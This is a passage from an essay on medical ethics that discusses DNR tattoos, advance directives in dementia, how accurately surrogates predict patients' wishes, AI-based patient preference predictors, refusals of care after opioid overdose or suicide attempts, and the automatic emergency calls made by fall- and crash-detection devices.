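The doctors treated the man's low blood pressure and the acid building up in his blood, but according to the patient-safety organization ECRI (2017), he never became alert enough to discuss his care. Gregory Holt, a critical care specialist, and his colleagues then called the hospital's ethics consultants, who advised them to honor the tattoo. Holt recalls in the University of Miami's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues* that the consultants thought it most reasonable to infer that the man meant it. The doctors wrote a DNR order. Social workers later obtained a copy of an official Florida order that matched the tattoo. The man died the next day, and nobody attempted CPR.

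In WGBH's *When a tattoo means life or death literally* (2018), Kenneth Goodman, a bioethicist on the case, argues that a man might sign a paper form and forget it, but would see his tattoo whenever he looked in a mirror. Removing a tattoo, though, takes money, time and some pain, whereas Georgette Malette could have torn up her card in a moment. A tattoo is therefore good evidence that someone was serious when he got it, but weaker evidence that he still agrees with it.

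In *DNR Tattoos: A Cautionary Tale* (2012), Lori Cooper and Paul Aronowitz described a 59-year-old man who came into the hospital for a leg amputation with "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest. He told them that he would want CPR. He had gotten the tattoo years before as the penalty for losing a drunken poker game with other hospital workers. They suggested that he have it removed, but he declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

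If the man whose tattoo came from a bet had gone into cardiac arrest before anyone spoke to him, honoring the tattoo would have taken away perhaps a one-in-five chance of survival. In Miami, ignoring the tattoo could have led to CPR that the patient had formally refused, and perhaps several weeks on a ventilator before someone found his order. Doctors can stop life support when they learn that a patient did not want it, but they cannot revive someone who has been dead for an hour, which favors treating first while someone looks for evidence, as Holt's team did. Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues (2018), in *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*, nevertheless found it "most troubling" that the team had first planned to override such a prominent refusal.

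The critics have a point when there is no time left to search. If the Miami man's heart had stopped an hour after he arrived, the doctors would have had only the tattoo to guide them. It spelled out the whole instruction and included a signature, so it looked much more like a refusal than the letters "DNR" would. Under the European test from *Pindo Mulla*, the doctors would have needed a reason to doubt this man in particular before ignoring it, and another patient's lost bet is not such a reason. Holt does not recommend tattoos. He told WHYY that this one gave the team "more pause than help", and he would prefer a registry that every emergency room could search.

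### Margo's directive

Both men with tattoos could have changed their minds. But dementia can change what someone enjoys and cares about while taking away the capacity to reconsider an earlier decision. The best-known dispute about this is between Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher who called hypothetical consent no consent at all, and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser.

They argued about Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mysteries, though she seemed to resume the story at a random place each time, and painted the same simple picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagines that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she refused treatment for any other life-threatening disease.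 Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Someone may have a critical interest in staying independent or in not ending her life in a way she finds degrading. Margo can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so in Dworkin's view her earlier judgment still stands. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives, including how they end, according to their own convictions. He allows that others might find it unforgivable to let such a cheerful woman die, but insists that treating her would violate her autonomy.

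Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people do not plan their lives as a whole but take things as they come. People also sign directives with little idea of what living with dementia is like, and by the time they know, they cannot revise them. She doubts that the earlier Margo should have such power over the present one, who enjoys her days and will die without antibiotics. If dementia has changed someone enough, one can even question whether they are the same person who signed the directive.

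Dresser's point about ignorance is a reason for better directives, and someone who had nursed a parent through dementia might know exactly what she was refusing. Her doubt about identity is less convincing, because if Margo had become a different person, it would be hard to explain why she still owned her house. But Margo's present happiness is difficult to set aside. She has current pleasures and wishes that count against a directive, unlike an unconscious patient such as Leif Lindholm. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows them some weight, because an advance refusal loses its force if the patient has done something clearly inconsistent with it, and the Act does not expressly require her to have had capacity at the time.

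Dworkin's position is easier to accept for CPR than for antibiotics. The antibiotics would probably give Margo back the life she enjoys, whereas CPR would probably fail, and if it succeeded, it might well leave her with further brain damage. The present Margo would therefore lose much less if doctors honored a refusal of CPR.

### How well relatives guess

Most people sign no directive, so doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child, who decides for the patient. In much of the world, surrogates must use "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen.

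To test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in imaginary scenarios and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report that surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than legally appointed next of kin. Discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy either, and several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

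*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over who were living with a partner. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's medical wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27.3 percent were wrong about whether their partner wanted CPR, and some others said they did not know.

They did much better when asked whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely, with 81.3 percent answering correctly. But 94.6 percent of the participants would refuse it, so a stranger who assumed that everybody would refuse could have expected to be right more often than the partners. Knowing someone for decades seems to have added little to knowing what most people want, at least on this question.

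### Predicting from other people's answers

A patient preference predictor builds on that observation. It is a program that uses the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude version in 2007. It used the same rule for every patient, predicting that they would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. Both scores are above 68 percent because these cases were easier than average.

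Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. Given an unconscious patient's details, the model might predict that 80 percent of similar people would refuse a feeding tube.

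Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, were the first to build such models with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey program as Meier's study. They trained three models to predict whether someone would want CPR. One used demographic facts, another used information that a health record would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They tested the models by five-fold cross-validation, in which a model learns from four-fifths of the data and predicts the rest, repeating this until it has predicted every fifth. The best model's average accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.

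This is a real but small improvement. Guessing "yes" for everyone in the related Swiss study would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The samples are not identical, but the model was probably only five or six percentage points more accurate than that. It was also trained on answers from people, most of whom did not know how seldom CPR succeeds, so even a perfect score would show only that it could predict their uninformed answers.

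An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish between giving unwanted CPR and withholding wanted CPR. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 patients would want CPR. If staff attempt it on everyone, 350 receive it against their wishes and nobody is denied a wanted attempt. A model with 70.6 percent accuracy makes 294 mistakes. If these are split evenly between the two kinds, 147 people receive unwanted CPR and 147 die without the attempt they wanted. Following the model is better only if an unwanted attempt is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one. For someone who thinks that wrongly withholding CPR is twice as bad, attempting it on everyone is better. Programmers could make the model safer by having it advise against CPR only when it was very confident, but it would then spare fewer people an unwanted attempt.

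### Predicting from a patient's own words

A model based on other people's answers will tend to be wrong about anyone unusual. Critics also object that a patient's age, sex or income is the wrong kind of reason for a decision about her life. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version meant to answer both complaints. They would start with a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from a huge collection of writing, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on one person's words.

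The training material could include emails, blog posts, health records, and answers to questions about treatment that the patient gave while competent. If she had left too little, relatives could supply more. Developers could give medical statements more weight than shopping history by training the model on them more times. A doctor could then ask the model what the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives.

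Proponents of a personalised patient preference predictor had no working system in 2024, and there is still little evidence of how well one would work. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. But participants were using the prototype to think through their values, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of answers they gave separately. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's survey answers about 85 percent as accurately as a repeat questionnaire would have, though the survey was not about medical treatment.

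Marchegiani thinks the study is poor support, because the researchers gave the model each interview to read instead of fine-tuning it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani 2026) poses a dilemma for the whole proposal. Suppose a patient once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her doctors and family should read that message themselves, with its date and context, because a fine-tuned model cannot show them whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer in her style, but it will fill the gap with what people in general tend to say.

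Marchegiani would use a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word. Her dilemma overlooks the possibility that someone may leave hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and religion that individually settle nothing but together suggest an answer. A model might combine them better than a tired relative could. But relatives can check a quotation more easily than a prediction, so the search tool seems the better place to start.

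### Does an accurate prediction have any authority?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Suppose a future model that is right 95 percent of the time predicts that an unconscious woman would refuse CPR. The model's greater accuracy helps answer the factual question, but it doesn't support the moral claim.

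Earp and colleagues argue that one way to respect a patient's autonomy is to "get the right answer" about what she wants. Critics object that a machine cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a son has recently talked with his mother and correctly reports what she wants, doctors will listen to him even if he doesn't understand why she wants it.

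The son in this example, however, is reporting what his mother said, as Donald Werth could have done, while the model predicts a choice she may never have considered. The comparison works better for relatives who are guessing. Doctors already act on their guesses, which are wrong about a third of the time, and it would be odd to ignore a more accurate one because it came from a computer.

*Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* (Daus 2025) disputes the claim that personalized predictors respect autonomy better because they are more accurate. If the woman were awake, her doctor would still have to ask her what she wanted, even if the model were 95 percent accurate. If she asked for CPR, her answer would settle the matter and the model's prediction would carry no weight, even if it surprised everyone who knew her that she wanted CPR.

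So an accurate prediction is evidence about a decision, and lacks the authority that Enoch calls sovereignty. But when the woman cannot decide and has left no instructions, others have to rely on evidence. A reliable prediction that she would refuse CPR gives her doctors a reason not to presume consent, just as a relative's report would. They can still set the prediction aside for better evidence, such as a friend's report that she said the opposite last week, but they could not set aside her own informed refusal in this way.

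In Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, critics of the personalized predictor fear that families and doctors would be morally or even legally bound to follow an accurate one, and so unable to choose what they thought best for the patient. The worry is reasonable, because a hospital's lawyers may find it hard to defend a doctor who ignored a 95 percent prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that they intend the model to inform surrogates, usually alongside other evidence, and not to decide alone.

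Some patients will also care how others reach the decision. A woman might prefer her husband's poor guess to a program's good one, or object to anyone searching her emails. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. A more accurate prediction would not satisfy the wishes of this sizable minority, so hospitals would need to ask people in advance whether they want a prediction.

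A better use for the model would be to help people state their wishes in advance. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive, which the person would correct while still competent. The corrected document would record the person's own decision, and a wrong guess would take a few minutes to fix. This would work only if people read the draft carefully, and many might sign whatever the software proposed, much as T signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her.

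## Rescue after an overdose or a suicide attempt

Doctors have to guess a patient's wishes only while the patient cannot speak. After an opioid overdose, the patient may be able to speak again within minutes. Suppose a woman injects heroin, and a friend finds her unconscious and barely breathing. A paramedic gives her naloxone, a drug that blocks the effects of heroin, fentanyl and other opioids. She wakes up feeling sick and says she won't go to the hospital.

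The paramedic did not need the woman's permission to give her naloxone. She could not answer, she might soon have died, and he had no reason to think she would refuse, since most people who overdose on opioids do not mean to. So he presumed her consent. Now that she is awake he can ask her, and she has refused further care. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* advises ambulance crews to respect such a patient's decision if she has regained capacity, and to resume standard care if she loses it again.

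The second half of that advice can fit with the rule that a refusal still counts after the patient passes out, depending on what she refused. She turned down a trip to the hospital and a few hours of observation there, but she did not refuse to be revived. If she stops breathing again before the ambulance leaves, the paramedic can give more naloxone without going against anything she said. If she had told him, with a clear head, that nobody was to revive her, the advice would be much harder to defend.

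### When the opioid outlasts the naloxone

Doctors want her to stay because naloxone may wear off before the opioid does. Naloxone works for about 30 minutes to two hours, while the morphine the body makes from heroin can act for three to five hours, and methadone lasts much longer. She could go home, fall asleep and stop breathing again, which doctors call rebound toxicity. They disagree on how long to watch for it. *A Case Report of Delayed Opioid Toxidrome After Administration of Naloxone* cites recommendations of one to four hours, then describes a patient whose symptoms came back despite four hours of observation, though a single case shows only that this can happen.

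Naloxone can also make it harder to tell whether she has capacity. In someone physically dependent on opioids, it can cause immediate withdrawal, with severe nausea, vomiting, diarrhea and misery, according to *Predictors of non-transport by emergency medical services after a nonfatal opioid overdose*. She may be able to repeat everything the paramedic tells her about rebound toxicity and still be too ill to weigh it. If the naloxone has only partly worked, the heroin may still be impairing her judgment.

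Neither possibility proves that she lacks capacity. Wanting to leave a place where she feels terrible is not irrational, particularly if she doubts that anyone there will help. *Impact of Bystander Naloxone on Emergency Medical Transport Refusal After Opioid Overdose* (Carnevale, Canning and colleagues, 2026) recommends that ambulance crews consider giving buprenorphine, a milder opioid that relieves withdrawal. If she still refuses once she feels better, withdrawal is less likely to be the reason.

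### Capable of deciding, but not choosing freely?

Marshall, Derse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revive and Refuse* that some patients who refuse to stay are not making an autonomous choice, even though they appear to have capacity. Smith, Smolenski and colleagues (2024) summarize the reasoning in *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals*. Intoxication and withdrawal are temporary, but many of these patients also have opioid use disorder, which has long-term effects on how people make decisions. They tend to take bigger risks for bigger rewards, prefer a small benefit now to a larger one later, and have trouble planning tasks with several steps. Many say the choices they make during addiction are not really their own.

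The argument also relies on how one-sided the choice looks, since staying takes a few hours and leaving could be fatal. The doctors also notice that some patients seem untroubled by having nearly died. Marshall and colleagues look for something between forcing patients to stay and simply letting them go.

In reply, Burdman (2024) accepts the conclusion but argues in *Autonomy, thin and thick* that it needs a more demanding idea of autonomy. Burdman explains that most bioethicists judge whether a choice is autonomous by the patient's own values. On that view, a refusal may not be autonomous if the patient would reject it at most other times, for example because she spends her calmer weeks trying to quit. But other patients' values do not shift in this way, so their own standards give no reason to question the refusal. To call it non-autonomous, a doctor has to say that these patients fail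 to value the right things. Burdman thinks this is sometimes justified, and compares such cases to anorexia, in which a patient may reason well but care more about losing weight than about staying alive.

He tries to limit the danger by requiring only as much ability to value things as a minimally meaningful life needs, and by presuming that adults have it. That is a low bar, but a doctor who met the patient ten minutes ago is poorly placed to judge whether she meets it. The argument is more convincing for a patient who, when well, rejects the choices she makes when ill. Even then, the paramedic would need to learn this from someone who knows her.

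Other critics think the patients are being sensible. Frederique, Ferguson and Dodd (2024), in *Why Patients Leave*, point out that people who use drugs may face contempt from hospital staff, go without treatment for pain or withdrawal, and risk arrest, deportation or losing custody of their children. *Resisting Inadequate Care is Not Irrational* adds that patients of every kind leave hospitals against medical advice, often because of work or family, without anyone questioning their autonomy. On this account, there are reasons on both sides of the choice. Marshall and colleagues mention stigma and fear of the police, but treat them as difficulties that make a bad decision worse, when they may be good reasons for the decision.

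Smith and colleagues' comparison with heart patients raises a further problem. They interviewed people considering a pump that helps a failing heart. One man had a 60 percent chance of surviving a year without it. He remembered the figure correctly, but said that a truck might just as easily hit him while he changed a tire. Others refused because living with tubes and wires was "not me". Smith and colleagues present these as similar impairments of autonomy, but few people would want a hospital to detain the first man. If misjudging a risk or disliking a device were enough to invalidate a refusal, many ordinary refusals would not count.

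They also suggest that the gap between capacity and autonomy may be mostly illusory, because a decision that really isn't the patient's own is strong evidence that she lacked capacity all along. This seems right, since the capacity test already requires that she be able to weigh the information, and a craving that prevents her from doing so is a reason to find that she lacks capacity. Doctors would then use the research on addiction to know what to look for when they assess her, instead of treating it as a second ground for overriding her after she has passed the test.

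### How many people die after refusing

Whether refusing observation is reckless depends on how often people who refuse it die. Across seven studies of people whom ambulance crews left at the scene after giving naloxone, four of 4,912 patients died within 48 hours, or about one in 1,200. JournalFeed's *Refusal of transport after naloxone rescue* (2016) summarizes one of these studies, from Los Angeles, in which one of 205 patients who refused transport died within a day, from heart disease and heroin. At the overall rate, detaining 1,200 people for two days would prevent at most one death.

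These figures probably understate the danger. In a Copenhagen study, researchers never identified 1,517 of 4,762 patients, so they could have missed deaths. People alert enough to argue with a paramedic are also likely to be healthier than those who are not. Above all, most of the patients had taken heroin, and none of the seven studies involved fentanyl.

In 2015 and 2016, when fentanyl was spreading in British Columbia, paramedics there took 8,659 people to the hospital after an overdose and did not take another 1,644. Over the following year, the risk of dying from an overdose did not differ significantly between the groups. *Heightened mortality risk after a non-fatal opioid overdose* (2024) followed 890 patients in Oslo whom ambulance crews treated between 2014 and 2018, when fentanyl was not yet common in Norway. After severe overdoses, the risk of death was particularly high in the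 first week, but patients left at the scene had no higher risk than those who went to the hospital.

Carnevale and colleagues analyzed Connecticut data from November 2019 to June 2024, when fentanyl was already common. Of 15,025 people who survived an overdose and received naloxone, 1,196 did not go to the hospital, and the share rose from about 4 to 12 percent over the period. Refusal was more common when a bystander had given the first dose (16 percent) than when a police officer, firefighter or paramedic had (6 percent). The database does not record whether anyone who refused died later, and it counts everyone who did not go to the hospital as having refused. *Prehospital Buprenorphine* describes short-term mortality after refusal as relatively low. It also cites studies in which 22 to 73 percent of patients declined transport, so Connecticut may not be typical.

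The months after an overdose are much more dangerous than the first two days. HealthDay's *One-Year Mortality 8.6 Percent After ED Visit for Opioid Overdose* (2026) reports on 28,488 people in Ontario who went to an emergency department after an overdose in the fentanyl era. About one in 12 died within a year, mostly from another overdose, so reaching a hospital is not enough to keep people alive. The better reason for going is the chance to start methadone or buprenorphine, which Frederique and colleagues say can cut the risk of a fatal overdose by 60 percent. They add that few hospitals prescribe methadone for addiction.

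JournalFeed's *Risk of EMS Transport Refusal After Naloxone* reports that people who declined transport later needed naloxone again at 1.66 times the rate of those who went to the hospital. This may be because the hospital helped, or because people who refuse were already at greater risk. Either way, months of treatment depend on the patient's cooperation, and holding her for four hours could easily lose it.

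Racine (2024), in *Autonomy and Its Constrictive Effects on Our Ethical Lenses and Imaginations*, makes the more modest suggestion that patients may leave because they are bored. A hospital could give them a more comfortable place to wait, something to do, or the company of someone who has been through an overdose. It could do this without deciding whether the patient is autonomous. These changes would also help test the claim that the refusals are irrational, since a patient who stays once the wait is bearable was probably refusing because of the wait.

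### Kerrie Wooltorton's letter

The woman who had taken heroin was not trying to die, so the naloxone gave her something she wanted. After a suicide attempt, the patient may refuse the rescue itself. In September 2007, Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old woman from Norwich in England, swallowed poison and called an ambulance. She had brought a letter, dated three days earlier, in which she refused life-saving treatment and asked only for care to keep her comfortable. She explained that she had called the ambulance because she did not want to die alone, and that the call did not mean she wanted doctors to save her.

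Wooltorton had poisoned herself several times over the previous year and accepted treatment each time. Doctors had diagnosed a personality disorder, and she was distressed about being unable to have children. She was conscious when she reached the hospital. When the staff asked what she wanted, she referred them to the letter. Alexander Heaton, the consultant in charge, judged that she had capacity and sought a colleague's opinion and legal advice. He thought treating her against her will would be unlawful, so the staff kept her comfortable, and she died the next day.

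At the inquest in 2009, the coroner, William Armstrong, found that treatment would probably have saved Wooltorton, but that she had capacity and had refused it knowing she would die. The doctors therefore could not lawfully have forced it on her. Newspapers misleadingly presented the case as a suicide by living will. The Mental Capacity Act's rules on advance refusals did not come into force until October 2007, after her death, and she had still been able to speak for herself, so her letter mattered mainly as evidence of what she meant.

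Critics doubted that she had capacity. Someone who is poisoned, desperate and mentally ill may understand that she will die and still be unable to weigh that against anything else. Her earlier acceptance of treatment could mean that her wish to die came and went, or that she had now made up her mind. The letter supports the second reading, because in it she anticipated and answered the doubt about the ambulance. However, a letter written before the crisis does not show that she could reconsider her decision during it. Doctors needed to hear her reasons that day, but she had asked them not to question her at length.

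Others asked why the hospital had not used the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows doctors to detain patients and treat their mental disorders whether or not they have capacity. The Court of Appeal had already accepted that such treatment could include tube-feeding a patient whose disorder made her refuse food. Treating the effects of a poison might also count, though this was less certain. English law is awkward here because a patient with capacity can refuse treatment for a physical illness even if she will die, but might lose that protection if doctors classify the treatment as part of her psychiatric care.

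American practice gives doctors more room to intervene. According to *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, suicidal thoughts can trigger an emergency exception to refusal even in a patient who has capacity. That exception would probably have saved Wooltorton. It also makes the patient's reason for refusing decisive, which English courts have tried to avoid. A suicidal patient who understands the situation as well as a Jehovah's Witness does can still lose the right to refuse, while the Jehovah's Witness keeps it.

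### Treating first and asking later

The main argument for treating someone like Wooltorton is that if doctors let her die and she lacked capacity, the mistake cannot be undone. If they treat her and she proves to have had capacity, they have wronged her, but she is alive to say so. A soft paternalist can therefore support treating her for long enough to find out whether she has capacity.

This reasoning is sound, but without some limit it would justify overriding too many refusals. Suppose that letting someone die because of a defective refusal is 50 times as bad as giving a competent patient a day of treatment she does not want. Then doctors should treat whenever the chance that the refusal is defective is greater than one in 51, or about 2 percent. Hardly any doctor could be 98 percent sure that a stranger's refusal is valid. By the same calculation, Shulman could have ignored Malette's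 card, and doctors could override most refusals that could lead to death.

One way to limit the argument for delay is to require a specific reason for doubt and some prospect of resolving that doubt. Wooltorton's changes of mind over the previous year were such a reason, and a careful psychiatric interview might have resolved the doubt. Malette's doctor had no comparable reason. This requirement also prevents doctors from repeating the argument every day. Without it, they could justify delay indefinitely, because one more day is always a short wait and each day of life is worth a great deal.

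How long "short" is then depends on the cause of the doubt. Intoxication and withdrawal may improve within hours, so there is a good case for persuading the woman revived with naloxone to wait, and for holding her briefly if she cannot follow what anyone tells her. Severe depression may take weeks to respond to treatment, and a personality disorder may last for years. In *Hospitals Are Not Prisons*, Wright objects that Marshall and colleagues' argument has no limiting principle. The objection applies most clearly to opioid use disorder. If the long-term effects of addiction invalidate a refusal tonight, they will probably still do so next week, so waiting would not resolve the doubt.

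Legal time limits are only a rough guide to how long a patient should be held. Many American states allow an emergency psychiatric hold of about 72 hours. In England, a doctor can hold someone who is already a hospital inpatient for up to 72 hours, and detention for assessment can last up to 28 days. Such limits protect patients from being forgotten, but they do not justify holding every patient for the full period. If a psychiatrist establishes on the first afternoon that the patient has capacity, this removes the doubt that excused the intervention.

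A short intervention does not always preserve the choice. The man at the unsafe bridge can still cross once an interpreter has explained the danger, and Ms B could have accepted ventilation during an assessment and then had it switched off. But a patient whom doctors have cured of poisoning has no treatment left to refuse. Supporters of intervention can correctly answer that her right to be left alone did not include a right that her attempt should succeed, so saving her takes away less than it may seem to. But if she had capacity all along, the day of forced treatment was no less a violation.

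Considering only the risk of death leaves out other harms of forced treatment. Staff may have to restrain or sedate a frightened person. *Revive and Respect* (Cabey, Duffield and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Marshall and colleagues for playing down the dangers of restraint and the physical effects of withdrawal. Detention can also make people afraid to seek help later. Catherine Shine refused to go to a hospital during her last asthma attack, and her father said this was because doctors had once tied her down. Wooltorton called an ambulance because she expected to be able to refuse treatment and still have company. If she had expected force, she might have stayed at home, where nobody could have changed her mind.

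### What survivors think afterward

Many people who survive a suicide attempt are later glad that someone stopped them, and this could be treated as consent given afterwards. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents as relying on something similar when they restrict a child in ways the child will come to welcome. Applying the idea to adults requires evidence that they do come to welcome being stopped, which the best-known studies of survivors don't measure.

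Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off a bridge in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had come to a hospital after harming themselves. Typically, about 2 percent had died by suicide after a year, and about 7 percent after more than nine years. Some of these patients had not intended to die, so the review does not give the rate for suicide attempts alone.

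Both findings suggest that a wish to die is often temporary, which gives doctors a reason to doubt that a refusal made in the middle of a crisis is settled. But people who go on living after a rescue do not necessarily endorse it. Someone may stay alive for her children's sake and still resent what the doctors did to her.

People give more mixed answers when asked directly. Priebe and colleagues (2009), in *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*, interviewed psychiatric patients in England a year after hospitals had admitted them against their will. About 40 percent thought the admission had been justified. Approval may be higher among people treated after a suicide attempt, because many of these patients had not been suicidal and an involuntary stay on a psychiatric ward is different from one night of treatment for poisoning. The researchers also could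 not reach everyone, and the missing patients may have been angrier than the rest or just busier. Still, people who detain a patient cannot assume that she will approve later.

As with Mr G's grateful patients, approval from most survivors could not serve as permission for treating the rest. The intervention has also changed the people who approve of it. It may have treated a depression that had distorted their judgment, or just given them time to get used to what happened, and only the first would show that their earlier refusal was defective. The evidence is one-sided too, because patients whom doctors allowed to die cannot say whether they would have been grateful for treatment.

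So later endorsement is a better reason to doubt a refusal than to override one. It would be more useful if someone asked for it before the next crisis. A person who has recovered could record that she wants treatment if she attempts suicide again, even if she refuses it at the time. The doctors who treated Wooltorton after her earlier poisonings had several chances to ask her about this. People who use opioids could also record that they want naloxone but not a night in the hospital. The Oslo crews treated one patient 27 times, so they had many chances to ask.

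## Fall alarms and care robots

The woman who took heroin survived because a friend found her in time. People who fall at home or crash on an empty road may be alone, and some watches and phones can now call an ambulance for them. The sensors can detect a hard impact and any movement afterward, but the devices cannot examine the user, so the call depends mainly on whether the user answers an alert.

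### From the fall to the call

When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. She can call the emergency services from the alert or dismiss it by tapping "I'm OK". According to Apple, if she does neither but is moving, the watch waits for her response instead of calling automatically. If she stays still for about a minute, it begins a 30-second countdown with an alarm that gets louder, so that someone nearby may hear it. Unless she cancels, the watch then calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message about the fall and gives her location. It also sends a message to her emergency contacts.

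The wait is shorter after a severe car crash. According to Apple, an iPhone or Apple Watch shows an alert for 10 seconds, then counts down for another 30 before calling emergency services. Google gives somewhat different timings for its Pixel Watch.

| Device and event | Before the countdown | Countdown | Total before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, hard fall | About a minute without movement | 30 seconds | About 90 seconds |
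| iPhone or Apple Watch, car crash | 10-second alert | 30 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Pixel Watch, hard fall | About 30 seconds before the watch rings | 60 seconds | About 90 seconds |
| Pixel Watch, car crash | None | 60 seconds | About 60 seconds |

Some Pixel Watches can also detect that the wearer has no pulse. According to Google, the watch starts a check-in, which disappears if it finds a pulse or movement. After about 15 seconds the watch adds a loud sound and a countdown, which the wearer can dismiss. The minute of stillness that Apple allows after a fall would be too long for someone whose heart has stopped.

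An older copy of Apple's crash instructions gave a second countdown of 10 seconds. The extra 20 seconds in the current version help an unhurt driver who is looking for a phone under the seat, but they also make an injured driver wait longer. Both companies warn that their watches may mistake other high-impact activity for a fall. A wearer who doesn't cancel a false alarm in time should stay on the line until a responder answers, then explain that she doesn't need help.

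On these devices, silence and stillness count as consent to a call for help, but a tap on "I'm OK" is final. Nobody checks whether the person who tapped it was competent, and someone with a concussion can still tap it. The movement test has a similar weakness. A confused person who keeps trying to stand up is moving, so an Apple Watch will not call for help unless he asks.

Some wearers have agreed to automatic calls in advance, but many have probably never thought about it. Apple turns fall detection on for wearers who have given their age as 55 or over, and crash detection is on by default. Someone who has never opened the settings has given little more consent than people gave to the PolyHeme trial by not wearing an opt-out bracelet. The default still seems reasonable, because most people would want an ambulance if they were lying unconscious, and anyone who objects can switch the feature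 off beforehand.

### When a guess is good enough

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a general rule for acting on such guesses in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He developed it for a much less serious problem, scheduling meetings. His program, LookOut, read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule one. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

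The program either acts or does not, and the user either wants it to act or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a value and weights it by its probability. The program should act when the expected value of acting is higher than that of not acting.

For a fall alarm, only two differences matter. Let *B* be the benefit of a needed call, meaning how much better it is to call than not to call for someone who needs help. Let *C* be the cost of an unneeded call, including the wearer's embarrassment and the dispatcher's wasted time. If *p* is the probability that the wearer needs help, calling brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit is larger than the cost when

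*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

Setting *B* to 1 gives the threshold from the thrombolysis example, where *k* stood for *C*. The stroke doctor had to use one estimate for everyone, because none of the patients could answer. A watch can get a better estimate for each wearer by asking.

Horvitz treats asking the user as a third option, besides acting and doing nothing, and values its outcomes separately. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but a user who wants the calendar would rather get it without being asked. The program should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is low, ask when it is moderate, and act when it is high. A fall alarm has reason to ask even when the probability that the wearer needs help is low, since an unhurt wearer can answer in a few seconds.

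Silence had the opposite effect in LookOut. If the user did not reply, the program's animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, because the user was probably busy. It also disappeared when the user answered "no" or "go away", which Horvitz compares to the manners of a courteous butler. After a hard fall, however, a person who does not reply may be unconscious.

### An invented example

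This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule uses a wearer's answer. A watch detects 10,000 hard falls, and the wearer needs help after 5 percent of them. After each fall, the watch asks the wearer whether she is all right.

| Response | Among the 500 who need help | Among the 9,500 who do not | Probability of need after this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 400 (80%) | 190 (2%) | About 0.68 |
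| "I'm fine" | 25 (5%) | 9,025 (95%) | About 0.003 |

Of the 590 wearers who are silent, 400 need help, so silence raises the probability of need from 0.05 to about 0.68. Of the 9,050 who say they are fine, only 25 need help, so that answer lowers the probability to about 0.003. The remaining wearers respond in some other way.

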